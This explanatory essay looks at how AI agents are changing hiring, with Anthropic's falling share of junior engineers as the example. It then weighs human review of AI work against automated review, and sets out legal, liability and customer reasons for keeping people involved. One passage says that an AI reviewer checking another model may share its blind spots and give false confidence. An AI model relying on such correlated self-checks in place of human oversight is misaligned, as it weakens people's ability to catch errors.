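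Hiring also shifted away from junior staff, who made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Hiring managers valued autonomy and judgement more, and specialised technical knowledge and the ability to carry out defined tasks less. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly says the company hires more people with long experience because their intuition is now worth more.

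The number of junior employees can grow even as their share falls. 腾讯科技 reports that Anthropic tripled in size within a year and that its technical jobs also increased. If a department grew from 100 people to 300 while its junior share fell from 21% to 14%, it would have 42 junior employees instead of 21. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Most did not report this, even though they worked at the same company and could use the same models. Differences in their teams' work may explain some of the variation, but the models' capability had not forced all the managers to make the same hiring decision.

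Anthropic is also one unusual company reporting on itself. It sells the agents, and one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, since Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were in a privileged position, with early access to the newest tools.

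American payroll records show a similar pattern among young workers in exposed occupations, which makes the fall in junior hiring more credible. But Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the study, wrote in July that Anthropic's research showed no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. It could equally be an exception, because few employers write as much software, grow as fast or have as much access to AI.

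### Two forecasts about review

Wilmers and colleagues' findings support two opposite forecasts. As AI does more of the work, people's jobs may come to consist mainly of reviewing it, or companies may automate the review too.

The kind of work that AI speeds up most may also need human review. McCrory told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with people's most complex tasks, so human oversight is worth more there (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). Anthropic's hiring managers seem to agree, since they now look for judgement. Models have improved greatly since January, but an employer that gives them harder tasks as they improve may still need someone who can tell whether the results are good.

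If agents spend 80% of a session waiting for people, the session would take a fifth as long without those waits. That gives a company a strong reason to take people out of the session and have machines review the work. According to Hochstein, some Anthropic employees already use one agent to review another's output, or to sort other agents' requests and decide which deserve attention.

An AI reviewer can displace a human one without being as good. If a second AI removed half the errors at little cost before human review, a person who caught the same share as before would prevent only half as many. An error would then have to cost twice as much for human review to be worth paying for. But two similar models may make similar mistakes. If both overlook the same forged invoice, the second AI's approval only makes the employer wrongly confident that the invoice is genuine.

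Both forecasts could come true in the same office. Suppose a tool pays 10,000 invoices a month and gets 3% wrong, and a clerk checks a random sample of 300. The clerk can expect to find about nine errors, enough for a rough estimate of the tool's error rate, but about 290 others go through. The clerk now does only review work, and the tool has replaced the clerk on the other 9,700 invoices.

Human review also depends on having people who can do it. Hochstein points out that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. A company that recruits only experienced people saves the cost of training and relies on other companies to train them. If most companies do the same, good reviewers will become scarce and expensive, which will make machine review more attractive even if it is no better. Raisch and Krakowski cite research in which automation made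 the remaining staff less skilled and more complacent.

Whether better AI and competition leave employers less choice will probably depend on the task. A second program can often test whether a piece of software works, but there is no comparable test of whether a company hired the right person, because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

### Reasons to keep a person that do not depend on capability

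People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could do. By one exposure score that Anthropic used, language models could help with 90% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs, but records of actual use cover far fewer. City AM's *Anthropic*, a news report on this research, says the gap may last for years because of legal constraints, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems and the need for human oversight. Better AI could solve the problem of connecting to existing systems and reduce the need for oversight, but it would not change the law.

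The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the company must then let them ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can't be sure of avoiding the rule by having an employee click "approve". The right belongs to individuals, so a supplier company can't use it when a tool rejects its invoice. Where such a rule applies, it also binds an employer's rivals, so obeying it doesn't put the employer at a competitive disadvantage.

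Liability gives workers only limited protection from replacement. Raisch and Krakowski argue that machines cannot take responsibility because they lack intentions, so people must keep some control over the tasks they answer for. They also cite studies in which people who bore overall responsibility for a process checked it more carefully. But a company can be liable for a mistake that no employee made. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because liability makes errors more expensive whoever makes them, it gives employers a reason to keep human review while people catch mistakes that AI misses, but it would give them a reason to replace people if human involvement began to add mistakes.

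Customers may also insist on dealing with a person. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. Its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, so the case doesn't show that customers would reject an assistant that solved their problems equally well. Customers' preference for a person should matter most where human contact is part of what they are paying for. Axios gives the example of therapists, who could spend more time with clients if AI did their paperwork. A manufacturer's suppliers, by contrast, have little reason to care who checked their bills as long as they are paid the right amount on time.
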